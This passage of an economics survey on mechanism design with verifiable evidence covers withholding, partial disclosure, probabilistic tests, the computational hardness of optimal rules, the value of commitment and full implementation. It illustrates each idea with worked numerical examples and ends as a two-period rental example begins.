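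### Withholding and delay

Agents who can only withhold evidence satisfy the nested range condition. Let $E(t)$ be the set of documents that type $t$ holds, and suppose an agent may show any subset of them. Type A can pass for type B if A holds every document B holds. If A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A also holds every document C holds, so A can pass for C.

The same is true of delay. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) gives the standard example of people who can claim to have arrived later than they did, but not earlier. Similarly, a firm that learned of a defect in March can pass for one that learned in April, and both can pass for one that learned in June. Agents who can both hide and delay documents can pass for anyone who has fewer documents, or who got the same ones later, and this relation is transitive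 too.

A revised revelation principle therefore still holds. As long as the rules are in force when the evidence arrives, the designer need only consider rules under which agents report their types and present all their evidence as soon as they get it.

The argument fails if agents can hold evidence back only for a limited time. Suppose research teams collect samples that stay usable during the month of collection and the following month. A funder wants to pay teams that gained access to their site in February or March, but not those that had access in January. If the funder pays teams that present a sample in February, the January teams will wait a month and present theirs then. The funder can instead pay only teams that present a usable sample in March. The February teams then wait until March, when the January teams' samples have spoiled. This is the three-grade example with months in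 place of grades, and the funder succeeds only because the February teams delay.

Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, showed that even where truthful rules suffice, evidence that works in one direction can make otherwise impossible efficient trade between a buyer and a seller possible. Myerson's trading example, in which the object is worth 0 or 80 to the seller and 20 or 100 to the buyer, illustrates how. Some worthwhile trades had to fail there, partly because a seller who valued the object at 0 could claim to value it at 80.

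Now suppose a seller at 80 can prove it by showing a standing offer from someone else, while a seller at 0 has no such offer. A mediator can then get every worthwhile trade to take place by setting a price of 20 when a seller at 0 meets a buyer at 20, 40 when a seller at 0 meets a buyer at 100, and 80 when a seller at 80 meets a buyer at 100. An honest buyer at 100 gains 60 half the time and 20 the other half, for an average of 40. Claiming to be at 20 would bring a gain of 80 half the time, which is also 40 on average, so the buyer has no reason to lie. An honest seller at 0 expects to gain 30 and would expect 40 from claiming to be at 80, but has no offer to show as proof.

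### Agents who can show only part of their evidence

In all these cases of pure withholding, agents could have shown all their evidence. Often they can't, for example because a form takes only one attachment or a hearing lasts ten minutes. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a pianist who can play both classical music and blues but has time for only one piece. A piece in one style doesn't prove that the pianist can play the other.

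Bull and Watson call evidence normal if every type $t$ has an item $e_t$ that proves it holds everything $t$ holds:

$$e_t\in E(t')\ \Rightarrow\ E(t)\subseteq E(t').$$

An item here can be a bundle, such as a folder of documents. If agents may present any combination of what they have, the full folder always meets the condition, so the evidence is normal. Bull and Watson proved that the designer can then ask every agent to report its type and present this maximal evidence, whatever the designer's goal.

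Without normality, the evidence an agent should present depends on the designer's goal. Suppose job applicants have a degree, a licence or both, but the form takes only one attachment, so nobody can prove they have both. If the employer wants to favour everyone with a degree, it needs applicants with both to attach the degree, since otherwise people with only a licence could pass for them. If it instead wants to favour everyone with a licence, it needs those same applicants to attach the licence.

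The nested range condition fails here as well. If applicants with both a degree and a licence are supposed to attach the degree, someone with only a degree can pass for one of them. An applicant with both can pass for someone with only a licence, but someone with only a degree can't.

Rewarding only the applicants who have both documents is harder still, because whichever document the employer requests, an applicant with only that one can supply it. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a solution that goes back to Glazer and Rubinstein (2004). The applicant first claims, without proof, to have both documents, and the employer then tosses a coin to decide which one to request. An applicant who produces it gets 1 dollar, and one who fails to pays a fine of 10 dollars. An applicant with both documents always gets the dollar. An applicant with only one would be equally likely to get the dollar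 or pay the fine, for an average loss of 4.50 dollars, and so does not claim to have both.

A fine of 1 dollar would be enough with two documents, but more documents require a larger fine. An impostor who lacks one document out of ten escapes nine times in ten, so the fine must be at least nine times the prize. Ben-Porath and colleagues consider such large fines unnatural in many settings. If the employer can do nothing worse than refuse the prize, the coin toss doesn't work, because an impostor has nothing to lose and may win.

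When two parties know the same facts, a limit on the evidence they can present also makes the order in which they speak matter. In an adaptation of an example by Bull and Watson, a builder should receive a fee if only one of the roof and the boiler still leaks, but not if both do. Everyone knows that at least one of them leaks. The client, who would rather not pay, has a photograph of each leak but must show exactly one.

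Suppose the builder and the client speak at the same time, and a client with both leaks is meant to say "both" and show the roof. A builder who left both leaking might claim that only the roof leaks. To deter this, the designer must refuse the fee when the builder says "only the roof" and the client says "both" and shows the roof. But the designer would hear and see the same things if only the roof leaked, the builder was honest and the client lied. To deter the client's lie, the designer must award the fee. No rule can deter both lies, and the same conflict arises if the client is meant to show the boiler.

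The conflict disappears if the builder speaks first. The client can then answer with a photograph of any leak the builder left out, and an honest builder will have left out none. More generally, *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability* (Deneckere and Severinov, 2008) showed that a single round of messages is not enough when agents can't send every combination of their messages. One round suffices if the evidence is normal or if every type considers the same outcome the worst. In the builder's case, simultaneous statements would work if both parties faced a heavy fine whenever their accounts differed.

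### Presenting evidence as an action

Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz restored the revelation principle without any condition on the evidence. They treat presenting a document as an action, like delivering goods, rather than as a message. Following a 1967 suggestion by John Harsanyi, they assume that every type can attempt to present every document, but that a type attempting to present one it lacks suffers a ruinous loss of utility. All types then formally have the same options, so Myerson's 1982 theorem, which covers agents who take actions as well as report, applies directly.

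In the resulting direct mechanism, the agent names a type without proof, and the designer assigns an outcome together with the evidence that the agent must present. Strausz had already repaired the three-grade example in this way. An applicant who says "I am grade 2" is admitted on condition of filing a grade-3 report. A grade-2 applicant can now state their grade truthfully and meet the condition. A grade-1 applicant could make the same claim but couldn't file the grade-3 report. The filed report still overstates the grade-2 applicant's quality, but the designer knows that and has asked for it. On this view, Green and Laffont's original rule failed to be truthful because their model allowed no communication apart from the report itself.

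The designer's power now depends on whether it can enforce the condition. For example, a tax authority with a northern and a southern office wants every inspector to work away from home. Inspectors value the office near home at 1 and the other at 0. Each has a card that proves where they come from, but can choose not to show it.

If the authority can enforce a rule that every post requires a card, it can reserve the southern office for people with northern cards and the northern office for people with southern cards. An inspector who wants to stay at home would then need a card from the other region. If inspectors remain free to show nothing, the authority has to send those who show no card somewhere, and inspectors who live near the office it chooses will withhold their cards. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz use a pair of types with these payoffs to prove that control over evidence has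 value. All of that value comes from being able to rule out some of the agents' options for what to present, in this case presenting nothing.

The inspectors' evidence is normal, since each card proves everything its holder could prove. So when evidence is normal, the designer knows what to ask for but can't be sure that agents will comply. The designer also needs an outcome for incomplete evidence that is unattractive to everyone who could present it. Suspension without pay would work here, since it is worth −1 to inspectors from both regions. More generally, control has no value if there is an outcome that all types like least. A designer who can levy fines always has such an outcome, which may be why economists have paid little attention to the distinction.

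Control also loses its value if some inspectors really have no card. The authority has to post them somewhere, and an inspector from that region can hide a card and pass for one of them, even if contracts are perfectly enforceable. The authority's plan then fails with or without control. Dye's model has this structure, so researchers who use it can ignore who controls the evidence.

Random assignment can partly replace control. Suppose there are three offices and three kinds of inspector. Each kind values the office the authority intends for it at 2, one of the others at 3 and the remaining one at 0, and each office is the favourite of a different kind. Any fixed posting for silent inspectors would tempt the kind that prefers that office to hide its card. If the authority instead draws a silent inspector's office at random, silence is worth $\tfrac13(2+3+0)=\tfrac53$ to every kind, which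 is less than the 2 they get by showing the card. The authority never has to hold the draw, because nobody stays silent. This would fail with only two offices, because an honest inspector there gets 0 and any draw that includes the home office is worth more.

### Imperfect tests and costly lies

In the models so far, an agent either can or can't pass for another type, but real checks are less reliable. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) studies designers who can give an agent one pass-or-fail test after hearing its report. For example, a seller might ask a few questions to check that a buyer is a student, and some false claims will get through. The agent can always fail on purpose, and the designer can't distinguish this from real failure. A conservatoire can therefore use an audition to reserve a place for good pianists, but a charity can't use one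 to reserve remedial lessons for bad pianists, because good pianists can deliberately play badly.

Let $\alpha(B\mid A)$ be the probability that type A passes the test for type B, and suppose that honest agents always pass their own test. Ball and Kattwinkel show that the designer can assign one fixed test to each type, whatever its goal, exactly when

$$\alpha(C\mid A)\ \ge\ \alpha(B\mid A)\,\alpha(C\mid B)$$

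for all A, B and C. If every probability is 0 or 1, this is the nested range condition. In the three-grade example, each single step succeeds with certainty and the double step never does, so the condition fails. If single steps succeeded only half the time, it would be enough for grade 1 to pass for grade 3 a quarter of the time.

Where the condition holds, the designer can use fairly standard methods to find the best rule. Suppose buyers' values for an object are uniform between 0 and 1, and a buyer with value $v$ can pass for one with value $w$ with probability $e^{-|v-w|}$. A buyer who fails the test leaves without the object but pays nothing. In Ball and Kattwinkel's solution, the seller's marginal revenue from serving a buyer with value $\theta$ is

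$$\phi(\theta)=\theta-\int_\theta^1 e^{-(\xi-\theta)}\,d\xi=\theta-1+e^{-(1-\theta)}.$$

The integral measures how much the seller must concede to higher-value buyers, who might pose as this one, in order to serve this buyer. Marginal revenue is positive for values above 0.433. Without a test, the seller would do best by charging everyone 0.50, earning 0.25 on average. With the test, the seller serves everyone above 0.433 at prices that rise with value from 0.433 to 0.567, and earns 0.272. The buyer with the highest value could pay 0.134 less by claiming the lowest value served, but would fail the test 43% of the time and get nothing. A perfect test would let the seller charge all buyers their full value and earn 0.50.

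The restriction that a failed test costs the buyer nothing extra matters. With unlimited fines, even a weak test would work about as well as a perfect one, for the same reason that the coin toss worked on the job applicants.

Ball and Kattwinkel take the agent's ability to pass as given. In *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026) consider agents who must first search for evidence.

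Agents may also be able to falsify a report at a cost. In *Score-based mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) allow that cost to lie anywhere between zero and infinity. Their examples include families who give a false address to get a child into a school, and doctors who escalate a patient's treatment to move the patient up an organ waiting list. They too treat the formal submission as an action, so agents can be truthful in what they say at no cost. The best rule may still have some agents submit a falsified score.

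To see why, suppose in the example with three grades that overstating by one step costs 1, overstating by two steps costs 2, and a place is worth 1.5. If the designer admits only applicants who report grade 3, those from grade 2 will overstate to get in and those from grade 1 won't. If the designer also admits applicants who report grade 2, those from grade 1 will overstate by one step and get in too. Without fees, the designer can admit grade 2 and exclude grade 1 only by having grade 2 falsify its report.

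The designer can restore honesty by charging applicants who report grade 2 a fee of 1 for the place. A grade 2 applicant is as well off as before, and the designer collects the money that applicant would otherwise have spent on falsification. A grade 1 applicant would now have to pay 1 for the false report and 1 for the fee, which is more than the place is worth. This works because overstating by two steps costs no more than overstating by one step twice. Ball and Kattwinkel note that Kephart and Conitzer proved more generally in 2016 that truthful rules are enough if the costs of lying satisfy this triangle inequality.

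### Finding the best rule without the principle

When truthful rules aren't enough, the designer has to work out which false reports to encourage. With two outcomes and no lotteries, a rule is a list of reports to accept. Accepting a report lets in everyone who can make it, including people the designer wants to keep out, but rejecting it may exclude a good applicant who has no other report to make. With 40 possible reports, the designer has about a trillion lists to choose from.

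Zhang and colleagues proved that finding the best rule is NP-hard in these cases, even if there are only two outcomes and all types agree on which is better. If every such problem could be solved in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size), so could thousands of other problems for which no polynomial-time method is known. Allowing lotteries doesn't remove the difficulty. This is a worst-case result, so the best rule may still be easy to find when there are few types or the possible lies follow a helpful pattern.

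If the relation "can pass for" is transitive and all types rank the outcomes in the same way, standard algorithms can find the best rule quickly. Zhang and colleagues represent the problem as a network. Each way of cutting it in two corresponds to a rule, and the total capacity of the severed links equals the designer's loss under that rule. Links of infinite capacity exclude any rule that would give an agent a worse outcome than someone it could pass for. The best rule corresponds to the cut with the smallest total capacity. When the relation isn't transitive, the same method finds the best truthful rule, but a better untruthful rule may exist. In the example of the three grades, if all mistakes are equally bad, the method would lead to admitting everyone.

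When types have different preferences, finding the best truthful rule becomes hard again, even if the revelation principle holds. Zhang and colleagues show that without lotteries the problem is NP-hard with only three outcomes, even if the outcomes lie on a line and every type prefers outcomes closer to its favourite. If the designer may use lotteries, they can find the best truthful rule in polynomial time by solving a linear program.

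## Optimal rules when evidence can be withheld

An algorithm can find the best rule for a particular problem without showing how much the designer benefits from being able to commit to it. In a large class of problems, the designer gains nothing by promising to treat agents who disclose bad news no worse than those who stay silent. In Dye's model, where agents hide evidence of low values, this promise would remove their reason to withhold and let the designer see all the evidence. But to keep the promise, the designer would have to give up exactly what it hoped to gain from that evidence.

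### Rules that enforce themselves

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies problems like that of an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant who has held two earlier jobs. The employer wants to hire the applicant only if their average result in those jobs was high enough, but has time to check only one job. The applicant knows both results, wants to be hired regardless and can say anything. Suppose the results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the employer wants to hire applicants whose results add up to at least 1.

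If the employer hires anyone who can show a result of at least 1/2, it makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. Requiring at least 2/3 reduces this to a sixth, and no rule does better. Three applicants with results (0.6, 0.6), (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6) illustrate why. Only the first, with two good results, deserves the job. Whatever that applicant says to get hired, the employer can check just one job. If it checks the earlier job, the applicant with (0.6, 0.3) could have said the same thing and been hired, and if it checks the later job, the applicant with (0.3, 0.6) could have. The probabilities of a wrong decision about the three therefore add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle, and they prove the one-sixth minimum by sorting applicants into such trios.

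An employer would follow the 2/3 bar even without committing to it. An applicant who shows 0.6 has no result above 2/3, or he would have shown it. His other result is uniform between 0 and 2/3, so it reaches the required 0.4 only 40% of the time, compared with 60% if he had not chosen which result to show. The employer is then happy to reject him. An applicant who shows 0.7 deserves the job roughly two times in three, so the employer is happy to hire. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the best rule is always credible in this sense when there are two facts and the designer can check one of them.

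Lotteries can still be useful in their model, because the designer decides what to check. Suppose two witnesses each gave one of three possible accounts, with all nine combinations equally likely. A judge wants to release the suspect only if the accounts differ, but can investigate only one witness. The judge can ask the suspect's lawyer what both witnesses said, toss a coin to choose which one to investigate, and release the suspect if the lawyer reported different accounts and the one checked matches the report. A lawyer whose witnesses agree has to misstate one account and gets caught half the time. The judge is therefore wrong half the time in three of the nine combinations, or a sixth of the time overall. Without the coin, the judge is wrong in at least two of the nine.

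Randomizing acceptance doesn't help the designer if the agent chooses which evidence to show. Glazer and Rubinstein prove this in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006). They take the lowest acceptance probability in the rule that is neither 0 nor 1, say 0.6, and consider the agents for whom 0.6 is the best available chance. If at least half of them deserve acceptance, the designer loses nothing by raising 0.6 to the next probability up. Otherwise, the designer loses nothing by lowering it to 0. Repeating this step makes every acceptance probability 0 or 1.

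The resulting rules can look arbitrary. In one of their examples, five independent facts each support the speaker's case half the time. The listener wants to accept if at least three do, but the speaker has time to present only two. If the listener accepts any two supporting facts, it wrongly accepts the ten of 32 combinations that have exactly two. If it accepts only when the two supporting facts are both among the first three or are the last two, any speaker with at least three supporting facts can still present an acceptable pair. Only four of the ten combinations with exactly two supporting facts contain such a pair, so the listener is wrong in four of 32.

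No rule without lotteries makes fewer than four errors. The L-principle links each of the ten combinations with exactly three supporting facts to the three combinations with two that could imitate it. Adding up these ten constraints gives at least 10/3 errors, and a rule without lotteries must make a whole number of errors. The listener also has no reason to break the rule by accepting a speaker who presents the first and fourth facts. That speaker can have no other supporting facts, since a third would have provided an acceptable pair to show.

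In both of these models the designer can only accept or reject. Sher (2011) and Hart, Kremer and Perry in *Evidence Games* (2017) extended the result to a designer who has many possible actions and faces one agent. In their models, every type of agent ranks the actions the same way. Hart, Kremer and Perry also require that, whatever the designer believes, its expected payoff has a single peak as the agent's treatment improves. An employer who wants to pay a worker what the worker is worth meets this condition, because the employer's expected payoff falls steadily as the salary moves away from the best estimate of that worth.

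### Several agents

With several agents, the designer might use one agent's disclosures to put pressure on another, so commitment could matter again. Ben-Porath and colleagues proved in 2019 that it still doesn't when the designer's payoff has the form

$$v(a,t)=u_0(a)+\sum_i u_i(a)\,v_i(t_i).$$

Here $a$ is the decision, $u_i(a)$ is how much agent $i$ gets from it, and $v_i(t_i)$ is what the designer gains per unit of $u_i(a)$ when $i$'s type is $t_i$. The term $u_0(a)$ covers anything else the designer cares about. If there is one good to allocate, $u_i(a)$ is 1 when agent $i$ gets it and 0 otherwise, and $v_i(t_i)$ is the designer's value from giving it to $i$.

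The theorem also assumes that the agents' types are independent, that evidence is normal (each agent can present all of it together) and that agents care only about the decision and their own type. Finally, it assumes what Ben-Porath and colleagues call simple type dependence, which means that all types of an agent are indifferent between the same decisions and differ only in whether they want $u_i(a)$ to be high or low. This condition holds trivially if everyone wants the good.

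Under these assumptions, at least one optimal rule uses no lotteries, and the designer could reach the same decision for every combination of types in an equilibrium without commitment. Under the committed rule, agents present all their evidence and the designer disregards some of it, whereas without commitment they withhold the unfavourable evidence.

The best rule can also be robustly incentive compatible, meaning that agents do best by presenting all their evidence even if they know everyone else's type and report, and even if the others are withholding. Requiring this extra robustness normally gives the designer a worse outcome, but here it doesn't. Agents don't need to guess what evidence their rivals have, and the designer can hear them in public, one after another, in any order. In Myerson's trading example, by contrast, an eager seller gained from learning the buyer's report before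 reporting.

### The default winner

In the earlier example, a funder chooses between two equally promising applicants for one grant. Applicant A has evidence with probability 0.2 and applicant B with probability 0.9, so the funder values A at 0.47 and B at 0.24 when they are silent. The best rule gives the grant to A unless B proves a value above both 0.47 and any value A has proved. Ben-Porath and colleagues call this a favoured-agent mechanism.

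Under this rule, the winner is worth 0.617 on average. Suppose the funder instead promises to rank everyone who discloses above everyone who doesn't. Both applicants will now present any evidence they have, but the winner's average value falls to 0.53, barely better than the 0.50 from drawing lots. This is because 82% of the time at most one applicant has evidence, and the winner is then no better than average.

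A more careful promise might do better. A funder who could see all the evidence without having to reward anyone would get 0.623, so withholding costs it about 0.006. It can't recover any of this by commitment, for reasons that depend on who is disclosing or staying silent:

1. When an applicant proves a value in equilibrium, the funder already knows that value and already makes the best use of it.
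2. Some silent applicants are worth more than the funder's estimate. A B without evidence is worth 0.5 on average, but the funder puts it at 0.24. Both sides would gain if this B could stand out. It can't, because a B hiding proof of a low value could make any claim that it makes, and no promise changes that.
3. Other silent applicants are worth less than the estimate, such as an A with proof of 0.30. This applicant could present the proof and would do so for a reward. But a silent A wins whenever B fails to prove a value above 0.47, which happens 52% of the time, so the funder must offer an A who discloses at least a 52% chance of winning. The funder wanted the information in order to give this A the grant less often.

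The funder cannot do better by changing when an A with proof of 0.30 wins while keeping its overall chance at 52%. It does least harm by letting A win when B looks worst, which is when B has proved nothing above 0.47, and A already wins in those cases.

The general proof starts from the best rule with commitment and constructs an equilibrium without it. It first groups each agent's types by how well they do under the rule. Giving every type in a group the group's average treatment changes nobody's expected payoff, so the designer only needs to know which group each agent is in. Each agent then plays a separate game in which it tries to influence the designer's estimate of its value, using only evidence that fits its group, and the designer learns at least the group.

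Suppose the designer learned something else that let it beat the original rule. It could then commit to using this better response with a small probability and following the original rule otherwise. Agents would still be honest. Those who strictly preferred honesty would still prefer it if the probability was small enough, and those who were indifferent could only have imitated types in their own group, whose estimates they would not prefer to their own. The designer would therefore have improved on the best possible rule, which is a contradiction.

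The approach extends to other allocations. A funder with several identical grants gives them to the applicants with the highest ratings, using the silence value as the rating for any applicant who stays silent. Choosing one of ten colleagues for an unpleasant task is the same problem as allocating nine exemptions.

Default winners also appear when agents have no evidence but the designer can pay to check their claims. Ben-Porath and colleagues show how to convert some of these problems into problems with evidence. If values are uniform and checking an agent costs $c$, the agent's default rating is $\sqrt{2c}-c$. Suppose checking costs 0.08 for A and 0.02 for B, so their default ratings are 0.32 and 0.18. A wins unless B claims a value above 0.34, which is A's rating plus the cost of checking B. If B does, the funder picks the higher claim net of checking costs and checks it before paying.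 The default winner is now the applicant who costs more to check. Here, however, the funder must commit to checking. The threat of a check keeps claims honest, but once honest claims have arrived, a funder free to change its mind would skip the check to save money.

### Where commitment regains its value

If types are not independent, an agent's best choice may depend on what the others do. Suppose A and B get their evidence from the same laboratory, so that either both have it or neither does. When B presents evidence, the funder knows that A has some too, so A's silence strongly suggests that A's evidence is unfavorable. Whether A should disclose proof of 0.30 then depends on what A expects B to do, and robustness fails.

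The form of the designer's payoff matters because it ensures that each agent always wants to push the designer's estimate in the same direction. A manager who pairs employees of similar ability doesn't have such a payoff, because an employee who wants to join the team would like to look strong if the prospective partner is strong and weak if the partner is weak. Normality is less essential, at least with one agent. In Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 model, the speaker can present only part of the evidence, and the listener still gains nothing from commitment.

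Simple type dependence allows agents to want opposite outcomes. Suppose a government will build a hospital if the residents' total net benefit is positive. Each resident's net benefit is uniform between −1 and 1, and each can prove it with probability 0.5. Residents who would gain want the hospital and those who would lose don't, so the government can believe what they say about whether they would gain or lose, but not about how much. By the calculation for Dye's model, a resident who proves nothing counts as +0.41 if they claim to gain and −0.41 if they claim to lose. Residents therefore present proof only of gains or losses larger than 0.41. The government adds up the proven and assigned values and builds if the total is positive, and it would do so even without committing to this rule in advance.

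The result fails if types differ in more than direction. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) gives a counterexample with two types and three actions, which we can read as a funder choosing between no grant, a small grant and a large one. Of the applicants, 40% have sound projects and 60% have flawed ones. Applicants with flawed projects have a document that proves the flaw, but they can hide it. The payoffs, with a free parameter in the example set to 0.25, are as follows.

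| | No grant | Small grant | Large grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with a sound project | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Applicant with a flawed project | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Funder, if the project is sound | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Funder, if the project is flawed | 1 | −0.25 | −1 |

Without commitment, the funder gives nothing to anyone who discloses a flaw, so nobody discloses one unless silent applicants also get nothing. The funder does best by giving everyone a small grant, for an average payoff of 1.45. With commitment, it can promise a small grant to those who disclose a flaw and give silent applicants a large grant with probability 3/4 and nothing otherwise. Applicants with flawed projects get 0.75 either way, so they are willing to disclose. Applicants with sound projects gain from the lottery, and the funder's average payoff rises to 1.55.

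Both the promise and the lottery help the funder here because the two types weigh risk differently. The funder can separate them with little loss by offering a lottery that a sound applicant prefers to a small grant but a flawed applicant does not. This is impossible under simple type dependence, because all types are indifferent between the same lotteries.

Hancart also shows that the designer can do equally well without commitment if the agent has finitely many strategies and the designer's best achievable payoff, as a function of the rule it announces, is continuous at the best rule. The proof also requires the designer's payoff to be concave in the rule. Continuity fails in the grant example. If the funder raises the probability of a large grant for silent applicants from 0.75 to 0.76, everyone with a flawed project hides the flaw, and the funder's payoff drops from 1.55 to 1.40.

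Continuity is weaker than an earlier condition from Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, who showed that commitment has no value if the designer is indifferent among the agent's best responses. In another of Hancart's examples, an agent with Dye-type evidence can also secretly invest in its skills. The agent is sometimes indifferent about investing, but the designer strictly prefers that it invest, so the earlier condition fails. Commitment still has no value, because small changes in the rule never cause a sudden loss.

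The loss can be sudden when agents have to work to acquire evidence. Suppose a single agent, whose value is uniform between 0 and 1, can search for proof of it at a cost of 0.1. The designer can't observe the search, which succeeds half the time. The agent's payoff is the designer's estimate of its value minus any search cost, and the designer wants that estimate to be accurate. If the designer expects the agent to search, it estimates a silent agent's value at 0.41. Searching then raises the expected estimate by only 0.086, less than the 0.1 it costs, so the agent doesn't search and the designer learns nothing.

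A designer with commitment can announce that it will rate silent agents at 0.36. The gain from searching rises to 0.102, so the agent searches. The designer's average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.059, even though it deliberately underrates silent agents, whose true average is about 0.415. Without commitment, the designer would correct this underestimate after the search, and the agent would not search because it would expect the correction. Commitment has value here because it gives agents a reason to obtain evidence, whereas the earlier result concerned evidence they already had.

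### Making every equilibrium a good one

So far, the designer has needed only one equilibrium with the right outcome. There may be others, as in Whitmeyer's example of two agents who lie together. Full implementation is the stricter requirement that every equilibrium produce the outcome the designer wants. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, studied full implementation when all the agents know the relevant facts but the designer doesn't, as when a plaintiff and a defendant both know how much damage occurred.

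Ben-Porath and Lipman call a rule measurable if, whenever two states of the world call for different outcomes, at least one agent has different evidence in them. If the agents' preferences are the same in every state, no mechanism can implement a rule that isn't measurable. Agents with the same preferences and the same evidence in two states play the same game in both, so the equilibria are the same and the mechanism can't produce the different outcomes the rule requires. Ben-Porath and Lipman prove that measurability is also sufficient with two or more agents if the designer can impose fines larger than anything the agents have at stake.

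Suppose a contractor and a client both know whether some work is finished. The contractor can prove that it is finished, if so, but nobody can prove that it isn't. The decision about payment is worth at most 50 to either of them. In a mechanism like those Ben-Porath and Lipman describe, the contractor says whether the work is finished, and the client may accept or challenge the claim. The decision follows the contractor's claim either way. After a challenge, the contractor may present proof, and the following payments apply.

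| Contractor's claim | Contractor then presents proof | Contractor presents no proof |
|---|---|---|
| "Finished" | Both pay 60 | Contractor pays 61, client receives 60 |
| "Unfinished" | Contractor pays 60, client receives 60 | Contractor pays 61, client pays 60 |

Presenting proof always saves the contractor 1, so a challenged contractor presents it if the work is finished. The client therefore gains 60 by challenging a false claim and loses 60 by challenging a true one. A contractor who lies can expect a challenge and a fine of at least 60, which is more than the decision is worth, so the contractor tells the truth. In equilibrium, the client makes no challenge and nobody pays anything. Forgery is not a serious threat either, because forged proof would save the contractor only 1 and isn't worth making if it costs more than that.

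The mechanism relies on the client expecting that a contractor who has just told a foolish lie will still respond sensibly to a challenge. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, note that sequential mechanisms of this kind may fail if the agents are even slightly unsure of the facts. That is a reason to prefer mechanisms in which everyone reports at once.

Kartik and Tercieux (2011), in *Implementation with Evidence*, found that simultaneous mechanisms require a designer who can reward disclosure. Suppose three partners share 100 according to their output, and each can show any part of their output but no more than all of it. If everyone agrees on a report that overstates a partner's output, that partner can't show enough output to support it. If everyone agrees on a report that understates it, the partner can disprove the report by showing the rest, but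 needs a reason to do so. The designer can always provide one as long as the sharing rule never gives any partner the whole 100, because a partner who already had everything under the false report would gain nothing by correcting it.

These rewards differ from the ones that were worthless to the funder in that nobody collects them in equilibrium. They only have to make a false consensus unstable. Kartik and Tercieux show that very small incentives can be enough. Suppose there are at least three agents, the designer can make small transfers between them, and in every state at least one agent slightly dislikes lying. The designer can then implement any outcome it likes, even without hard evidence.

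Their proof, like one of Ben-Porath and Lipman's, uses an integer game. If the agents' reports disagree too much, each agent names a whole number, and the one who names the highest chooses the outcome. Everyone wants to name a higher number than the others, so such disagreement can't be an equilibrium. Integer games are mathematically convenient, but it is hard to imagine a court or a ministry using one. Banerjee and colleagues replaced the integer game with a mechanism in which two or more agents each report a state and present evidence once. Measurability is still necessary and sufficient when evidence is normal.

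They do this by treating lies differently according to who can refute them. In their example, a development firm and an environmental organisation both know that a project poses a medium threat to the environment. The firm wants the government to believe that the threat is low, and only the firm has the evidence that refutes this. The organisation wants the government to believe that the threat is high, which nobody can refute. But if the threat were high, both of them would have proof of it, and neither does. Measurability guarantees that if any irrefutable lie that would change the outcome were true, some agent would have evidence that is now missing.

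### When evidence turns up by chance

This last step fails if agents sometimes lack evidence that they could have had. Banerjee and Chen (2022), in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, give the example of a lawsuit in which both sides know whether the damage was low, medium or high. The plaintiff may have a document proving that it wasn't low. The probability of having it is 0.6 if the damage was medium and 0.4 if it was high.

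The court can't make use of the difference between the two probabilities. When the damage is medium, a plaintiff who has the document can present it two times in three and withhold it otherwise. The court then sees it with probability $0.6\times\tfrac23=0.4$, just as it would if the damage were high. Banerjee and Chen call this a perfect deception. If the litigants' preferences don't depend on the damage, they can behave in the medium case exactly as they would in the high case. Any profitable deviation would also have been available when the damage was high, so they have no reason to deviate. Any mechanism that gives the right outcome for high damage therefore has an equilibrium that gives the same outcome, wrongly, when the damage is medium.

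Banerjee and Chen prove that a designer who knows only a bound on the agents' stakes can achieve full implementation if and only if every perfect deception between states that call for different outcomes is one that evidence might refute. One state's evidence can imitate another's if the agent is at least as likely in the first state as in the second to hold any given collection of documents, and at least as likely to hold at least one collection from any given list. Deception therefore works in only one direction. For example, a plaintiff with high damage can't imitate one with medium damage, because nobody can present a document more often than they have it.

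A small change to the example restores implementation. Suppose that when the damage is high, the plaintiff has conclusive proof of it 5% of the time. A plaintiff with medium damage never has such proof and so can't match that frequency, even though no single document refutes the claim of high damage. The court can offer the defendant a bet that pays 1 cent if the plaintiff presents no conclusive proof and costs 20 cents if the plaintiff does. If the damage is high and the plaintiff presents everything, the defendant loses 0.05 cents on average. If the damage is medium, the defendant wins a cent every time, so the defendant's willingness to bet reveals that the claim of high damage is false.

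Lies are harder to deter when evidence refutes them only occasionally. If the chance of refutation is one in ten, as with the impostor who lacked one document out of ten, a simple fine would have to be about ten times the agent's stake. Banerjee and Chen avoid such large fines by asking each agent to forecast whether a neighbour will refute the claim on which everyone has agreed. A forecast of refutation triggers small rewards for presenting evidence, and cross-checks between the agents' reports then make the lie unprofitable to maintain. The fines stay in proportion to the stakes, though Banerjee and Chen don't suggest using the mechanism as it stands.

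Perfect deceptions also limit what a designer can learn about evidence rates. Suppose all the agents know that each of them has evidence with probability 0.9, but the designer thinks the probability might be 0.2. The agents can imitate the lower rate by presenting their evidence only two times in nine when they have it, since any document they hold could also exist under that rate. A mechanism that has to work in every equilibrium, whatever the agents' preferences, therefore can't make the outcome depend on which rate is correct.

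## When the designer cannot promise to ignore what it learns

In the evidence problems where commitment had no value, the designer made one decision and never dealt with the agent again. But a landlord renewing a lease, a ministry setting next year's targets and a firm revising its piece rates all use what they learned the first time. Revealing a favourable type today then brings tougher terms tomorrow, so the agent has a reason to hide it. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

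### One workshop, two leases

Suppose a landlord rents out a workshop one year at a time, for two years. A year's use is worth either 1 or 3 to the tenant, with equal probability, and the value is the same in both years. Only the tenant knows this value. The landlord has no costs, and both multiply second-year payoffs by a discount factor $\delta$.

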